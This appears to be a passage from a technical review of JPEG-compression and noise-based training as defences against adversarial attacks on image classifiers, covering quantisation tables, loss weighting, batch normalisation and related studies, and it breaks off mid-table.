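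They began with the colour space. From 10,000 ImageNet photographs and an adversarial version of each, they separated the perturbations from the images and applied the cosine transform to both. They then measured the standard deviation of each of the 64 coefficients, on the view that a network can learn more from a coefficient with a wide spread. The spreads in red, green and blue were nearly identical. After the usual conversion to one brightness channel and two colour channels, the spread was similar in the brightness channel but much smaller in the colour channels.

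Zhang and Gao attributed this to JPEG's reduction of colour resolution and concluded that conversion loses useful features. A simpler explanation is that red, green and blue values rise and fall together in most photographs. The colour channels record only the differences between them, so the values in those channels have a small spread at any resolution. In either case, a quantisation step that suits a channel with a wide spread sets most coefficients to zero in a channel with a narrow one.

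Their tests favoured staying in RGB. They used the same quantisation steps in both colour spaces against FGSM at 2/255. RGB was slightly worse at restoring the correct label with steps below 20, but with larger steps it kept more clean accuracy and was nearly twice as effective against the attack. The effect of the colour space also depends on the table, as their own table caused a drastic loss of accuracy when they combined it with the usual colour conversion. Salamah and colleagues offer some independent support for preserving colour. Their networks generally did better when JPEG kept the colour channels at full or half resolution than at the usual quarter, although no setting was best on every data set.

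To build the table, Zhang and Gao divided the perturbation's spread at each frequency by the image's spread. They ranked the 64 frequencies by this ratio and cut the ranked block along one of its 15 diagonals. Frequencies below the cut, where the image dominates, get a step of 16, and the rest get a larger step. A search chose both the larger step and the position of the cut.

The search tried steps from 1 to about 120 at intervals of 5. For each combination, it compressed 1,000 unaltered images and 200 adversarial ones and recorded how many the network classified correctly. It kept the combination that restored the correct classification for the largest number of adversarial images while lowering clean accuracy by less than 1%. This gave a step of 50, presumably rounded from 51, the nearest value on the grid.

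Two hundred adversarial images is a small sample for choosing among about 350 combinations. If the true success rate is 60%, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so the best-scoring combination may have won partly by chance. The 1% limit amounts to ten images. More importantly for the combined loss, the search scored each table only by how well it cleaned attacked images before classification, not by how well a network learned from the resulting copies. Zhang and Gao also do not explain how the quality factors they used in training, from 90 to 30, scale a table with two fixed steps.

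### Whether a step of 16 removes the perturbation

If no pixel value changes by more than ε brightness levels, no coefficient can change by more than 8ε. Zhang and Gao therefore set the step to 16ε, so that the change in any coefficient is at most half a step and should disappear in the rounding. They took ε to be 1, which gives the step of 16.

The argument works only for coefficients that are already multiples of the step. Coefficients of 97 and 100 both round to 96, but after a perturbation of 6, the first still rounds to 96 and the second rounds to 112.

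The remainder, which is the distance from a coefficient to the nearest multiple of 16, lies between −8 and 8. A perturbation of 6 carries the coefficient over a rounding boundary whenever the remainder is above 2. If all remainders are equally likely, this happens in 6 cases out of 16, and each time the coefficient moves by 16. The average change is

(6/16) × 16 = 6

so the perturbation survives on average. The same holds for any size of perturbation and any step.

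Averages matter because an attack adds up many small changes. Suppose 10,000 coefficients each change by 6, and each change pushes the network's score equally far in the wrong direction. The changes total 60,000 before compression. After compression they still total 60,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 775 if the remainders are independent, so rounding makes the perturbation noisier but leaves almost all of its effect intact.

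Rounding removes the perturbation where coefficients cluster near zero. Suppose the coefficients at one frequency have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. With a step of 50, everything between −25 and 25 rounds to zero, so adding a perturbation of 6 changes the result only when the original coefficient is above 19 or below −25. The average change falls from 6 to less than 0.01. With a step of 16, the average change would still be 5.5.

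Most of a photograph's small coefficients are at high frequencies, and Zhang and Gao assign the step of 50 to most of these. That step probably removes most of the adversarial noise, while the step of 16 mainly preserves the image. The step of 16 is also based on an attack that changes pixels by one brightness level, but their tests include changes of up to eight levels, which can move a coefficient by as much as 64, or four steps.

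The points above apply to compressing an incoming image. Training copies are made from clean photographs, which have no adversarial perturbation to remove, so the quantization table only determines which detail the network learns to do without. Training with a step of 50 at high frequencies makes the network rely less on fine texture.

### Adding noise after compression

Zhang and Gao add Gaussian noise to the compressed copy to imitate an adversarial perturbation with little computation, since noise needs no gradient. The supplement to their paper, *Combining Input Transformation and Noisy Training*, specifies a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 brightness levels, with the noise clipped at −4 and 4. This is the σ = 2/255 assumed above in the comparison between random noise and an FGSM step. Clipping lowers the effective standard deviation to about 1.9.

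The supplement shows the noisy copies beside FGSM images at ε = 4 and says the two look very similar. Visual similarity is a poor criterion for choosing the noise, because noise raises the loss much less than an FGSM step of the same length.

Noise added after compression reaches every frequency at full strength. The cosine transform preserves lengths, so noise with a standard deviation of 2 in the pixels also has a standard deviation of 2 in every coefficient. If the developer added this noise before compression, a coefficient near zero with a quantization step of 16 would round back to zero unless the noise exceeded 8, which happens about once in 16,000 draws. With a step of 50, the noise would almost never be large enough to change the result. The network would therefore see almost no noise at high frequencies, and jumps of a whole step at some other frequencies.

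Adding noise to the original images also affects every frequency, but only with compressed copies does the network learn to handle noise and missing detail together. Zhang and Gao contrast their method with randomised smoothing, which adds noise to original images. Smoothing classifies many noisy versions of each incoming image and takes the most common answer. This vote allows a mathematical guarantee of robustness, which Zhang and Gao's method lacks because it doesn't use a vote.

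However, they add the noise after compressing, which does not match their own test conditions, where the attacker perturbs the image before the system compresses it. After that compression, some coefficients have changed by whole quantization steps and the rest have not changed at all. To prepare the network for this, a developer would add the noise before compressing and make it strong enough to push coefficients across the rounding boundaries.

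Adding noise after compression better imitates an attacker who perturbs an already compressed image. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, using networks not trained on compressed copies. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, FGSM reduced an 18-layer ResNet to 23.4% accuracy on ordinary images and to 8.5% on images compressed beforehand. They attribute the difference to compression shrinking the margin between the correct class and its nearest rival. Some of the difference may arise because compression lowers the accuracy of a network not trained on compressed images, even without an attack. Either way, the result is a reason to try training on compressed copies with added noise, but the study did not test whether such training works.

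A noise standard deviation of 2 brightness levels is low. Zheng and colleagues saw their network underfit at about 25, so a developer has room to try stronger noise. It makes sense to keep the compression fixed while changing the noise, because otherwise either one could cause a change in accuracy.

### Compression compared with plain noise

Evidence is mixed on whether JPEG suits photographs better than random noise does. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared five ways of disturbing an image before classification: compression by frequency, fewer colour levels, compression by singular value decomposition (which keeps the strongest patterns in a matrix of pixels), Gaussian noise and uniform noise. They varied the strength of each and measured the resulting L2 distance from the input.

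PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks cut accuracy to zero. Every method restored it to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet, and each worked best at about the same L2 distance. Dziedzic and Krishnan concluded that the size of the disturbance matters more than its type.

This appears to conflict with the shuffling experiment by Dziugaite and colleagues, in which JPEG's changes stopped helping once they were shuffled randomly across the pixels. The difference is probably due to the attacks. Dziugaite and colleagues used FGSM, which takes a step of fixed size and may push an image well inside the wrong class. Dziedzic and Krishnan tuned their attacks to change the image as little as possible, which leaves it just across the class boundary, where almost any disturbance can push it back. The two kinds of change may therefore be interchangeable only against attacks that stop as soon as the label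 changes.

Compression fared worse once the attacker took a defence into account because, unlike noise, it is predictable, so an attacker can anticipate its effect. With half of the frequency information removed, compression kept accuracy as high as 50% against an attacker who ignored it, but accuracy fell to 0% when the attacker computed gradients through the compression. The attacker did not need to know that compression was in use. Images designed to defeat Gaussian noise left the compression defence with 4.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, whereas images designed to defeat compression left the Gaussian defence with 81.2%.

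Dziedzic and Krishnan also argue that disturbances give almost no protection against an adaptive attack unless the network was trained with them. Much of their evidence comes from noise inside the network. When they added noise to the weights only at test time, a standard deviation of 0.02 reduced the network's accuracy to chance. After training with noise, the network tolerated 0.07 and became more robust, but lost some clean accuracy. In a separate experiment, noise before every convolutional layer protected better than noise at the input alone. These networks were trained on disturbed inputs only and kept the noise at test time, so the results support training under the same conditions as testing. They are weaker evidence for a method like Zhang and Gao's, which uses noise only in training.

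### Learning the quantisation steps

A developer can also let training choose the quantisation steps. Ordinary rounding prevents this, because its output stays constant between boundaries and its gradient there is zero. In the method that Salamah and colleagues call JPEG-DL, a smooth function replaces the rounding. For a coefficient z and a step q, the output is a weighted average of the multiples of q:

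Q(z) = Σᵢ iq · exp(−α(z − iq)²) / Σⱼ exp(−α(z − jq)²)

The nearest multiple of q gets the largest weight. As α grows, the weights fall off more sharply and the function approaches ordinary rounding. With q = 1 and α = 5, a coefficient of 0.3 becomes 0.12, whereas ordinary rounding would give 0. Training adjusts the 64 quantization steps for brightness and the 64 for colour together with the network's parameters.

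Every training image passes through the compression layer, which stays in place after training. The method has no clean loss, so it corresponds to ξ = 0 in this report's notation, with a table that changes during training.

Clean accuracy rose by 0.7 to 1.6 points for seven networks on CIFAR-100 and by 0.2 to 0.4 points for three on ImageNet. The gains on the fine-grained data sets were larger, up to 20.9 points for a DenseNet on flowers. However, the DenseNet started at 51.3% accuracy, lower than a much shallower ResNet, and just equalising the images' brightness distribution raised its accuracy by 10.4 points.

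Discarding detail may contribute little to the gains. Three other ways of training through the rounding operation lowered accuracy more often than they raised it, and Salamah and colleagues attribute their improvement to the extra nonlinearity the layer adds to the network. A transformer-based network did best when every step in the table started at 1, the mildest setting available.

Salamah and colleagues tested robustness narrowly, attacking two CIFAR-100 networks with FGSM and five-step PGD at ε from 1 to 4. JPEG-DL improved accuracy by up to 15% against FGSM and up to 6% against PGD. Five steps make a weak attack, and the smooth rounding function can mislead an attacker who follows gradients. With q = 1 and α = 5, the function's slope is 0.13 in the middle of a rounding interval and 2.5 at the boundary, while its average slope is 1. The smaller gain against PGD, the stronger attack, would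 be expected if distorted gradients accounted for part of the benefit. Testing with more PGD steps or a gradient-free attack would help settle whether they do.

### Learned codecs

A codec pairs an encoder with a decoder. A learned codec replaces JPEG's fixed transform with neural networks trained to compress. Räber and colleagues tested two learned codecs, ELIC and HiFiC, as filters for incoming images. HiFiC trains its decoder against a second network that is trained to distinguish real images from reconstructions, so its output looks realistic even at very small file sizes.

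They attacked a ResNet and a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) with iterated FGSM at 8/255. The table shows percentage accuracy on Imagenette.

| Filter | ResNet, codec ignored | ResNet, gradients through codec | Transformer, codec ignored | Transformer, gradients through codec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 25 | 98 | 21 | 56 | 4 |
| ELIC | 98 | 28 | 97 | 20 |
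| HiFiC | 96 | 20 | 98 | 8 |

The learned codecs protected the transformer much better than JPEG did when the attacker ignored the codec. They also compressed images much more, to about 0.15 bits per pixel compared with 0.78 for JPEG, and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2 points. Most of the protection disappeared when the attacker used gradients through the codec.

Räber and colleagues used pretrained classifiers without retraining them. *Keep It Real* (2025) also used pretrained classifiers, testing compression models on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Neither experiment therefore shows whether learned codecs make better training copies than JPEG. Learned codecs might, because a copy that loses most of its data but still looks natural tests the network on different detail from a blocky JPEG.

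Computing time is a minor obstacle. Classification took 5 milliseconds per image without a filter, 8 with JPEG and 14 with either learned codec. Compressing each of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images once with a learned codec would therefore add about three hours. A developer could store the compressed copies and add new noise to them in each pass.

A learned codec also has its own weaknesses. *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (2026), a survey, describes small input changes that badly degrade a codec's reconstructions, including some that are computed on one codec but also work on another. It also describes hidden triggers, which are patterns that make a tampered codec misbehave. A developer who uses the codec only to make training copies exposes it to fewer hostile images but still has to trust whoever trained it.

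## How to set the weight on the clean loss

Zhang and Gao used a clean weight of 0.9 and published no comparison with other values, so nothing shows that 0.9 is a good choice for compressed copies. Other researchers have compared weights for related mixtures, in which the second image is adversarial, noisy or a blend of two photographs, but this evidence is indirect. An adversarial image, for example, is harder to learn from than a compressed one because the attacker computes it against the network as it trains, so a weight that suits adversarial images may not suit compressed ones.

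The right weight, like the choice of compression, depends on whether the finished system compresses incoming images. If it does, the network never receives an original image, so a low clean weight makes sense, and Das and colleagues set it to zero (ξ = 0). If it doesn't, a high clean weight is the safer choice.

### Weights in earlier work

Researchers state the clean weight, ξ, in different ways. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained on ImageNet in batches of 16 clean and 16 adversarial images and counted each adversarial image 0.3 times as much as a clean one, so ξ was 16/(16 + 0.3 × 16), or 0.77. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) started from an equal mixture and removed a fifth of the original clean images at a time. If every image in the batch counts equally, ξ falls from 0.5 to 0.44,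 0.38, 0.29, 0.17 and then 0.

*Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the weight on the adversarial loss, 1 − ξ. *MixProp* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2022) adds the loss on blended photographs to the clean loss at full weight, so each loss has half of the total weight.

| Work | Second image | Clean weight ξ |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Gao | Compressed, then noised | 0.9 |
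| Das and colleagues | Compressed | 0 |
| Goodfellow and colleagues | Adversarial, one step | 0.5 |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Adversarial, one step | 0.77 |
| Xie and Yuille | Adversarial, PGD | 0.5 down to 0 |
| Xue and colleagues | Adversarial, PGD | 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, *MixProp* | Blend of two photographs | 0.5 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Noised, with a consistency loss | No equivalent; α from 0.001 to 1 |

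Only the first two rows concern compressed copies, and neither comes from a comparison of weights.

A weight can look excellent under one attack and almost useless under another, as the results of Kurakin and colleagues show. Their one-step attack pushed each image towards the class that the network rated least likely. At ε = 4/255, training with a clean weight of 0.77 raised accuracy under this attack from 27.2% to 74.0%, while clean accuracy fell only from 78.4% to 77.6%. Under the iterated version of the same attack, the trained network's accuracy was 7.5%, compared with 5.5% for an ordinary network. Changing the weight would probably not have helped much against the iterated attack, since the training images came from the one-step attack.

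They also tried training on clean images alone at first and adding the adversarial ones later. Delays of up to 40,000 iterations, in runs of about 150,000, hardly affected clean accuracy but lowered accuracy on strongly perturbed images by up to 4 points. If the same holds for compressed copies, a developer who adds the transformed loss only during fine-tuning may need a lower clean weight or a longer run to get the same effect.

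### Stability training

Zheng and colleagues come closest to testing weights on compressed images, though they trained on noisy copies and used a consistency loss. Using an Inception model, a large convolutional classifier, they searched over noise levels from 0.01 to 0.4 (for pixel values between 0 and 1) and values of the weight α from 0.001 to 1. They then tested the network on ImageNet photographs saved as JPEG files, which they had not used in stability training.

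| Test images | Ordinary network, top-1 | With stability training, top-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 75.1% | 75.7% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 61.1% | 67.9% |

The difference on original images is well within the quoted statistical error of 0.3 points. Compression at quality 10 lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 16.7 points, and stability training recovered 6.8 of them. With stability training, the share of images with the correct label among the network's top five guesses rose from 83.0% to 88.3% at quality 10 and fell from 93.9% to 93.6% on original images.

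They also varied α with the noise fixed at 0.04. The gain on heavily compressed images appeared over a wide range of values. Even a small weight on the second term can have a measurable effect, since at α = 0.01 the network was already ahead on images below quality 80.

The results on image similarity agree. Zheng and colleagues trained a network to place similar images close together, then measured the distance between each of 650,000 photographs and its JPEG copy at quality 50. With α = 0.1 and noise of 0.2, the share of pairs closer than 0.1 rose from 76% to 86%. The image-ranking score also rose slightly with the consistency loss, from 7,312 to 7,368 on originals and from 7,286 to 7,360 on JPEG copies. It had collapsed when they trained on noisy copies with the ordinary loss.

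Part of the consistency loss's advantage may come from a smaller weight. Zheng and colleagues do not say how much weight the noisy copies had when the ranking score collapsed. If they added one noisy copy of each image to the training set and weighted it the same as the original, ξ would be 0.5, whereas the α values they quote with their results are 0.01 and 0.1.

None of these tests involved an attacker, so they do not show that the network became harder to fool. They do suggest that putting a small weight on the second term is an easy way to make a network tolerate compression, which is useful to a developer who compresses incoming images.

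### A sweep with adversarial images

*Puzzle Mix* (Kim, Choo and Song, 2020) reports a finer sweep. The method makes each training image from parts of two photographs and mixes their labels in the same proportion. Before mixing, it adds an adversarial perturbation to each photograph with probability p. The table gives the error rates of an 18-layer ResNet on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The FGSM attack used ε = 4/255.

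| Adversarial probability p | Clean error | FGSM error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.58% | 92.70% |
| 0.05 | 37.60% | 89.12% |
| 0.10 | 37.16% | 86.09% |
| 0.15 | 38.14% | 83.91% |
| 0.20 | 38.65% | 82.25% |
| 0.25 | 39.46% | 80.37% |
| 0.30 | 40.52% | 79.76% |

Raising the weight from 0 to 0.20 cut the FGSM error by 10.5 points and added 1.1 points to the clean error. The last step, from 0.25 to 0.30, cut the FGSM error by only 0.6 points and added another 1.1 to the clean error. Clean error was lowest at a weight of 0.10, but it was only 0.4 points lower than at a weight of 0, a difference that could be chance on a test set of 10,000 images.

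The probability p is not equal to 1 − ξ. On Tiny-ImageNet, Kim and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on the mixed photographs and a separate loss on the unmixed ones, so perturbed photographs received only about p/2 of the total weight, or a tenth at p = 0.20. They also scaled each perturbation by a random factor between 0 and 1. The whole sweep covers clean weights from roughly 0.85 to 1, so it does not test an equal mixture.

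The gains look much smaller under a stronger attack. On CIFAR-100, a larger network with p = 0.10 had an FGSM error of 47.2% at ε = 8/255, but seven-step PGD raised it to 90.2%. When Kim and colleagues dropped the random scaling, the FGSM error fell to 43.2% while the PGD error rose to 91.2%. A developer who tuned the method on FGSM alone would have picked the version that did worse against PGD.

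### Why the nominal weight misleads

A clean weight of 0.9 does not mean that the copies determine a tenth of each training step. The step depends on the gradients, and the two losses can have gradients of very different lengths. Let r be the length of G_q, the gradient of the transformed loss, divided by the length of G, the gradient of the clean loss. If both point the same way, the copies contribute

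(1 − ξ)r / (ξ + (1 − ξ)r)

of the update. With ξ = 0.9 and r = 3, this is 0.3/1.2, or 25%.

| Clean weight ξ | r = 1 | r = 3 | r = 10 | r = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 3% | 8% | 24% | 48% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 25% | 53% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 91% | 97% |

A well-trained network can reach a ratio of 30 on individual images. For cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to the correct label's score is that label's probability minus 1. Suppose the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on an original and 0.7 on its compressed copy. The derivatives are −0.01 and −0.30, so the copy's is 30 times as large. If the score responds to the network's parameters in about the same way for both images, the copy supplies 77% of the update at ξ = 0.9.

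Fine-tuning usually starts from such a network, which already fits most of its training images, so the compressed copies can dominate the early steps even at a high clean weight. Their influence shrinks as the network learns to classify them. The ratio stays near 1 on images that the network misclassifies in both versions. The same ξ can therefore have a stronger effect with heavy compression than with mild compression, so the best ξ is likely to change with the quality factor.

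To measure the ratio, the developer computes G and G_q separately on several hundred images at a few points during training, and records their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Large samples are better because the gradient of a small batch is noisy, and the noise adds to its length.

### When the two gradients conflict

The two gradients may also point in different directions. To first order, a small step against the combined gradient raises the clean loss only if

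cos φ < −ξ / ((1 − ξ)r)

where φ is the angle between G and G_q. With ξ = 0.9 and r = 3, the right-hand side is −3, which no cosine can reach, so the step always lowers the clean loss. The transformed loss rises if cos φ is below −(1 − ξ)r/ξ, or −0.33 here. At a high clean weight, then, a conflict mostly harms the transformed loss, and the network may learn little from the copies.

Xue and colleagues studied the conflict in adversarial training. They measured it as

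μ = ‖G‖ ‖Gₐ‖ (1 − cos φ)

where Gₐ is the gradient of the adversarial loss. They proved that μ has an upper bound that grows with the square of the perturbation size. In a test on two classes of MNIST digits, with a logistic regression model and an equal mixture, μ itself grew almost as fast. They also found conflict on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

The name is a little misleading, because μ is above zero whenever the gradients differ in direction, even at an angle of 60 degrees, where a step that lowers one loss also lowers the other. Doubling the length of both gradients quadruples μ, although the angle stays the same. The result is useful for compressed copies because it depends on the size of the image change. Mild compression changes an image little, so its gradient should seldom oppose the clean one, while the gradient from heavy compression may oppose it more often.

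Xue and colleagues replaced the fixed weight with one that depends on the angle between the clean and adversarial gradients. The developer picks a target cosine γ, such as 0.8. When the cosine between the gradients is at or below γ, the method adds just enough of the clean gradient to the adversarial one that the cosine between the sum and the clean gradient equals γ. When the cosine is above γ, it uses the clean gradient alone. For gradients of equal length and γ = 0.8, the equivalent clean weight is 0.40 at a cosine of 0.5, 0.57 at a cosine of 0, and 0.62 at a cosine of −0.5.

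Under this rule, the equivalent clean weight is almost 0 just below the target cosine and jumps to 1 just above it. If compressed copies give gradients close to the clean ones, with cosines above 0.8, the method would give the copies no weight. A developer would need to measure the cosines first and choose γ accordingly, so they would be tuning γ instead of the clean weight.

The reported gains over a fixed equal mixture are large on CIFAR-10 and smaller on CIFAR-100. With an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 82.4% to 86.6%, and accuracy under PGD at 8/255 rose from 47.0% to 74.4%. But AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, reduced the 74.4% to 63.0%. And accuracy under ordinary PGD was still 70.3% at 32/255, although a perturbation four times as large should do far more damage. A likely explanation is gradient masking, in which the attack fails to find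 useful gradients even though the network is still vulnerable.

*RegMix* (Liu and Ojha, 2025) used unequal weights that stayed fixed during training. It trained on adversarial images and added two consistency terms, one in each direction, between the network's outputs under random and adversarial perturbations, weighting one direction more heavily. A third term pulled the adversarial output towards the clean output. The three weights were 50, 20 and 20 on CIFAR-10; 200, 100 and 100 on Tiny-ImageNet; and 1,200, 700 and 700 on CIFAR-100. The number of classes does not explain the differences, because Tiny-ImageNet has the most classes but not the largest weights. A consistency weight from one data set is evidently a poor guide to the right weight for another.

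The third term lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.4% to 80.1% and raised accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, from 49.7% to 49.9%. Liu and Ojha let gradients flow through both the clean and adversarial outputs, so the term can move the clean prediction towards the adversarial one as easily as the reverse.

A developer can also postpone the choice of weight until after training. *Once-for-All Adversarial Training* (2020) makes the balance between clean and robust accuracy an extra input to the network, so the user can change it later without training a new network for each value. Zhang and colleagues, who describe the method in their review of earlier work, report that it saves a lot of time but does not raise the best clean or robust accuracy the network can reach. With compressed copies, one training run could cover the whole range of ξ, but the developer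 would still have to confirm the chosen value in a network trained for it alone.

### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation can cause poor results that are wrongly blamed on the weight. The layer normalises each batch with that batch's own mean and standard deviation during training, but uses running averages at test time. If clean and compressed images have different statistics, the mean and standard deviation of a mixed batch match neither kind of image.

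Suppose a share s of the batch consists of originals, and the means of the two groups are a distance D apart, with the same variance v. The mixed batch has variance

v + s(1 − s)D²

and its mean lies (1 − s)D from that of the originals. With v = 1, D = 2 and s = 0.5, both groups sit a full unit from the mean that the layer subtracts. With s = 0.9, originals are off by 0.2 and copies by 1.8.

Xie and Yuille found that the weight on the clean loss can greatly affect robustness. They trained 152-layer ResNets on ImageNet with PGD images at ε = 16/255 and tested them against 2,000 steps of PGD aimed at a random wrong class. Training on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial images gave 20.9% accuracy under this attack. Accuracy rose as they removed clean images, reaching 39.2% with none left. This appears to be strong evidence for a clean weight of zero.

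They then kept the equal mixture but gave the network two sets of batch normalisation layers, one for clean images and one for adversarial images, and shared all other layers. With the adversarial set, accuracy under attack was 38.3%. Separate normalisation recovered 17.4 of the 18.3 points lost, so the clean loss accounted for less than one point of the drop. With the clean set, the network classified 79.3% of clean images correctly, slightly more than the 78.9% for a network trained only on clean images.

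However, someone has to choose which set to use at test time. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) confirms that clean and adversarial images have clearly different statistics, and points out that the network receives no indication of which kind an image is. This is less of a problem with compression, because a developer knows whether the system compresses its inputs, and can use the statistics of the copies if it does and those of the originals if it does not. In the second case, some of what the network learned from the copies may depend on the unused layers, so it is worth testing both sets.

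*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019) also used separate layers, but to raise clean accuracy. With shared layers, mixing clean and adversarial images generally gave lower clean accuracy than ordinary training, which the paper attributes to the mismatch between the two kinds of image. Zhang and colleagues replaced the adversarial images with blends of two photographs, which are closer to the originals. The table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-100.

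| Training | 18-layer network | 50-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 75.7% | 77.1% |
| Half blends, shared layers | 77.5% | 78.6% |
| Originals and blends, separate layers | 78.1% | 79.7% |
| Originals and adversarial images, separate layers | 75.1% | 76.7% |

Blends helped even with shared layers, and separate layers came with a further gain of 0.5 to 1.1 points. Part of that gain may come from extra training, because the version with separate layers processed twice as many images per pass through the data. On distorted ImageNet photographs, the 18-layer network did about equally well with shared and separate layers. With shared layers, mildly compressed copies probably behave more like blends than like adversarial images, so sharing may do little harm.

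In the formula, s is the share of clean images in the batch, which can differ from ξ. If the developer computes both losses for every image in one batch, half of the batch is copies at any clean weight. If training instead draws the original with probability ξ and the copy otherwise, s is about equal to ξ. If originals and copies go through the network in separate batches, each group gets its own statistics during training, but the running averages still mix them. A sweep of ξ can therefore give different results under each arrangement. When fine-tuning a trained network, the simplest remedy is to freeze the running averages and normalize with them throughout, so that only the loss changes with ξ.

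### How to run a sweep

A good set of values of ξ to test is 1, 0.97, 0.9, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. From 0.97 to 0.25, each step roughly triples the weight of the transformed loss relative to the clean loss. Evenly spaced values would put too few points near 1, where the transformed copies may already supply a large part of the update. Everything except the learning rate should stay fixed, including the compression, the noise, the number of images per step and the handling of batch normalisation. A lower ξ can make the combined gradient larger, so a developer should check two or three learning rates at each end of the range.

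The run at ξ = 1 is the control, and it needs the same number of fine-tuning steps as the others. The network before fine-tuning is not an adequate control, because more training on clean images can change accuracy by itself.

Each weight needs to be tested with several random seeds. Kim and colleagues trained two almost equivalent versions of their method with ten seeds each, and the difference in accuracy between them had a standard deviation of 0.24 points across seeds. If the difference between two weights varies as much, five seeds per weight give it a standard error of about 0.11 points, which is enough to detect a difference of 0.3 points but not one of 0.1. Robust accuracy may vary more. Fine-tuning runs that all start from one trained network will understate the variation, so it is better to start from several.

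The number of test images limits precision too. At 75% accuracy, the standard error is 0.2 points with 50,000 images and 1.4 points with 1,000. Researchers often run slow attacks on a small sample. They should then use the same sample for all the networks but compute the perturbations separately for each one.

The main plot has clean accuracy on one axis and robust accuracy on the other, with one point per weight ξ and error bars across seeds. A weight is a poor choice if another weight beats it on both axes. A second plot should show accuracy against ξ for original and compressed images, each with and without an attack, because retraining may help only when the system compresses its inputs. A third plot, of the gradient ratio and cosine during training, helps explain the other two.

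The developer should decide beforehand how much clean accuracy to give up, say half a percentage point, and pick the weight with the highest robust accuracy within that limit. The best of seven noisy results is partly luck, so the developer should compute the final figures on images not used to choose the weight.

If the clean weight is too high, the network behaves like the control. Accuracy on compressed images does not improve, the loss on held-out compressed copies stays flat or rises while the clean loss falls, and the copies contribute only a few per cent of the update. If the clean weight is too low, the loss on the original training images ends up higher than in the control, and clean accuracy drops. The network may even classify compressed images better than originals. Another sign that the weight is too low is a large rise in clean error for a small gain in robustness. In the last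 step of the Puzzle Mix sweep, clean error rose by almost two points for each point that FGSM error fell.

Robust accuracy may also stay flat across the whole range of weights while accuracy on compressed images improves. This is a real possibility because random noise and compression bear little resemblance to an attack. In that case, the developer should choose the weight based only on accuracy on clean and compressed images, and use another method to improve robustness.

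## A full training recipe and its reported results

Zhang and Gao used the combined loss, their redesigned quantisation table and the added noise in one training procedure, which they tested on ImageNet. Their paper gives the only direct figures on how well the compression version works.

### The procedure

1. Take a network already trained on ImageNet, called M.
2. Make a copy of every training image, compress it at quality 90 with the redesigned table, and add Gaussian noise.
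3. Fine-tune M on the combined loss with ξ = 0.9, using stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.005 for 14 or 28 epochs (passes through the training set). This gives the network M90.
4. Repeat at quality 80, starting from M90, and continue in steps of 10 down to quality 30. Each network starts from the weights of the one before.
5. Keep M, M90, M70, M50 and M30, which makes classification faster than using all eight networks.
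6. Compress each incoming image, run it through the five networks, and combine their predictions.

The chain in the fourth step comes from Das and colleagues. M30 gets seven rounds of fine-tuning and M90 only one, so any difference between them may come from the amount of training as well as from the compression. Dropping M80, M60 and M40 saves no training time, because each is the starting point for the next network in the chain.

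Anyone repeating the procedure would have to guess at several settings. Zhang and Gao do not say whether the 14 epochs apply to each network or to the whole chain. Both 14 and 28 are multiples of seven, so the seven fine-tuned networks may have had two or four epochs each. The learning rate has "a decay of 94%", which could mean that it falls by 94% to 0.0003, or that it is multiplied by 0.94 each epoch, reaching 0.0021 after 14 epochs. Zhang and Gao also leave out the batch size, the hardware and the handling of batch normalisation.

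The paper and its supplement describe M differently. In the paper, M is the original network, unchanged. The supplement describes five trained networks, and its examples of training images include uncompressed photographs with added noise. If those images were used to retrain M, one of the five networks was trained on noisy, uncompressed images.

### Combining the five predictions

The paper's abstract describes the last step as a majority vote among the five networks, but its introduction describes averaging the networks' probabilities for each class and picking the class with the highest average.

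Majority voting and probability averaging can give different answers. Suppose three networks give "husky" a probability of 0.51 and "wolf" 0.49, while two networks give "husky" 0.05 and "wolf" 0.95. The majority vote is "husky", but the average probability is 0.33 for "husky" and 0.67 for "wolf". Averaging lets a confident minority win, which helps if the minority is right, but an attack can make networks confident in a wrong answer. Since the paper does not specify which rule produced its results, a replication should report results for both.

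### Two cheaper forms of adversarial training

Zhang and Gao compare their training with Free and Fast, two methods designed to make adversarial training take less computation. The usual version computes several gradients to build each adversarial image before updating the network.

*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method called Free, which trains on each batch m times in a row. Each backward pass produces a gradient with respect to the weights, which updates the network, and a gradient with respect to the pixels, which updates the perturbation. The next batch starts from the perturbation left by the last one. To offset the repetition, Free divides the number of passes through the data by m, so the total computation stays close to that of ordinary training.

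In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) went back to a single FGSM step per image. Their method, Fast, starts from a random perturbation within the permitted limit ε, takes one step of 1.25ε and clips the result. An epoch takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one, but the method needs far fewer epochs. It also saves time by training on smaller images at first and using lower-precision arithmetic.

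The table shows the ImageNet comparison, with ε in brightness levels and PGD run once from a random starting point. Running PGD from ten starting points, and counting an image as correct only if all ten attacks failed, lowered accuracy by at most 0.14 points.

| Method | Epochs | Hours | Clean, ε = 2 | PGD, ε = 2 | Clean, ε = 4 | PGD, ε = 4 |
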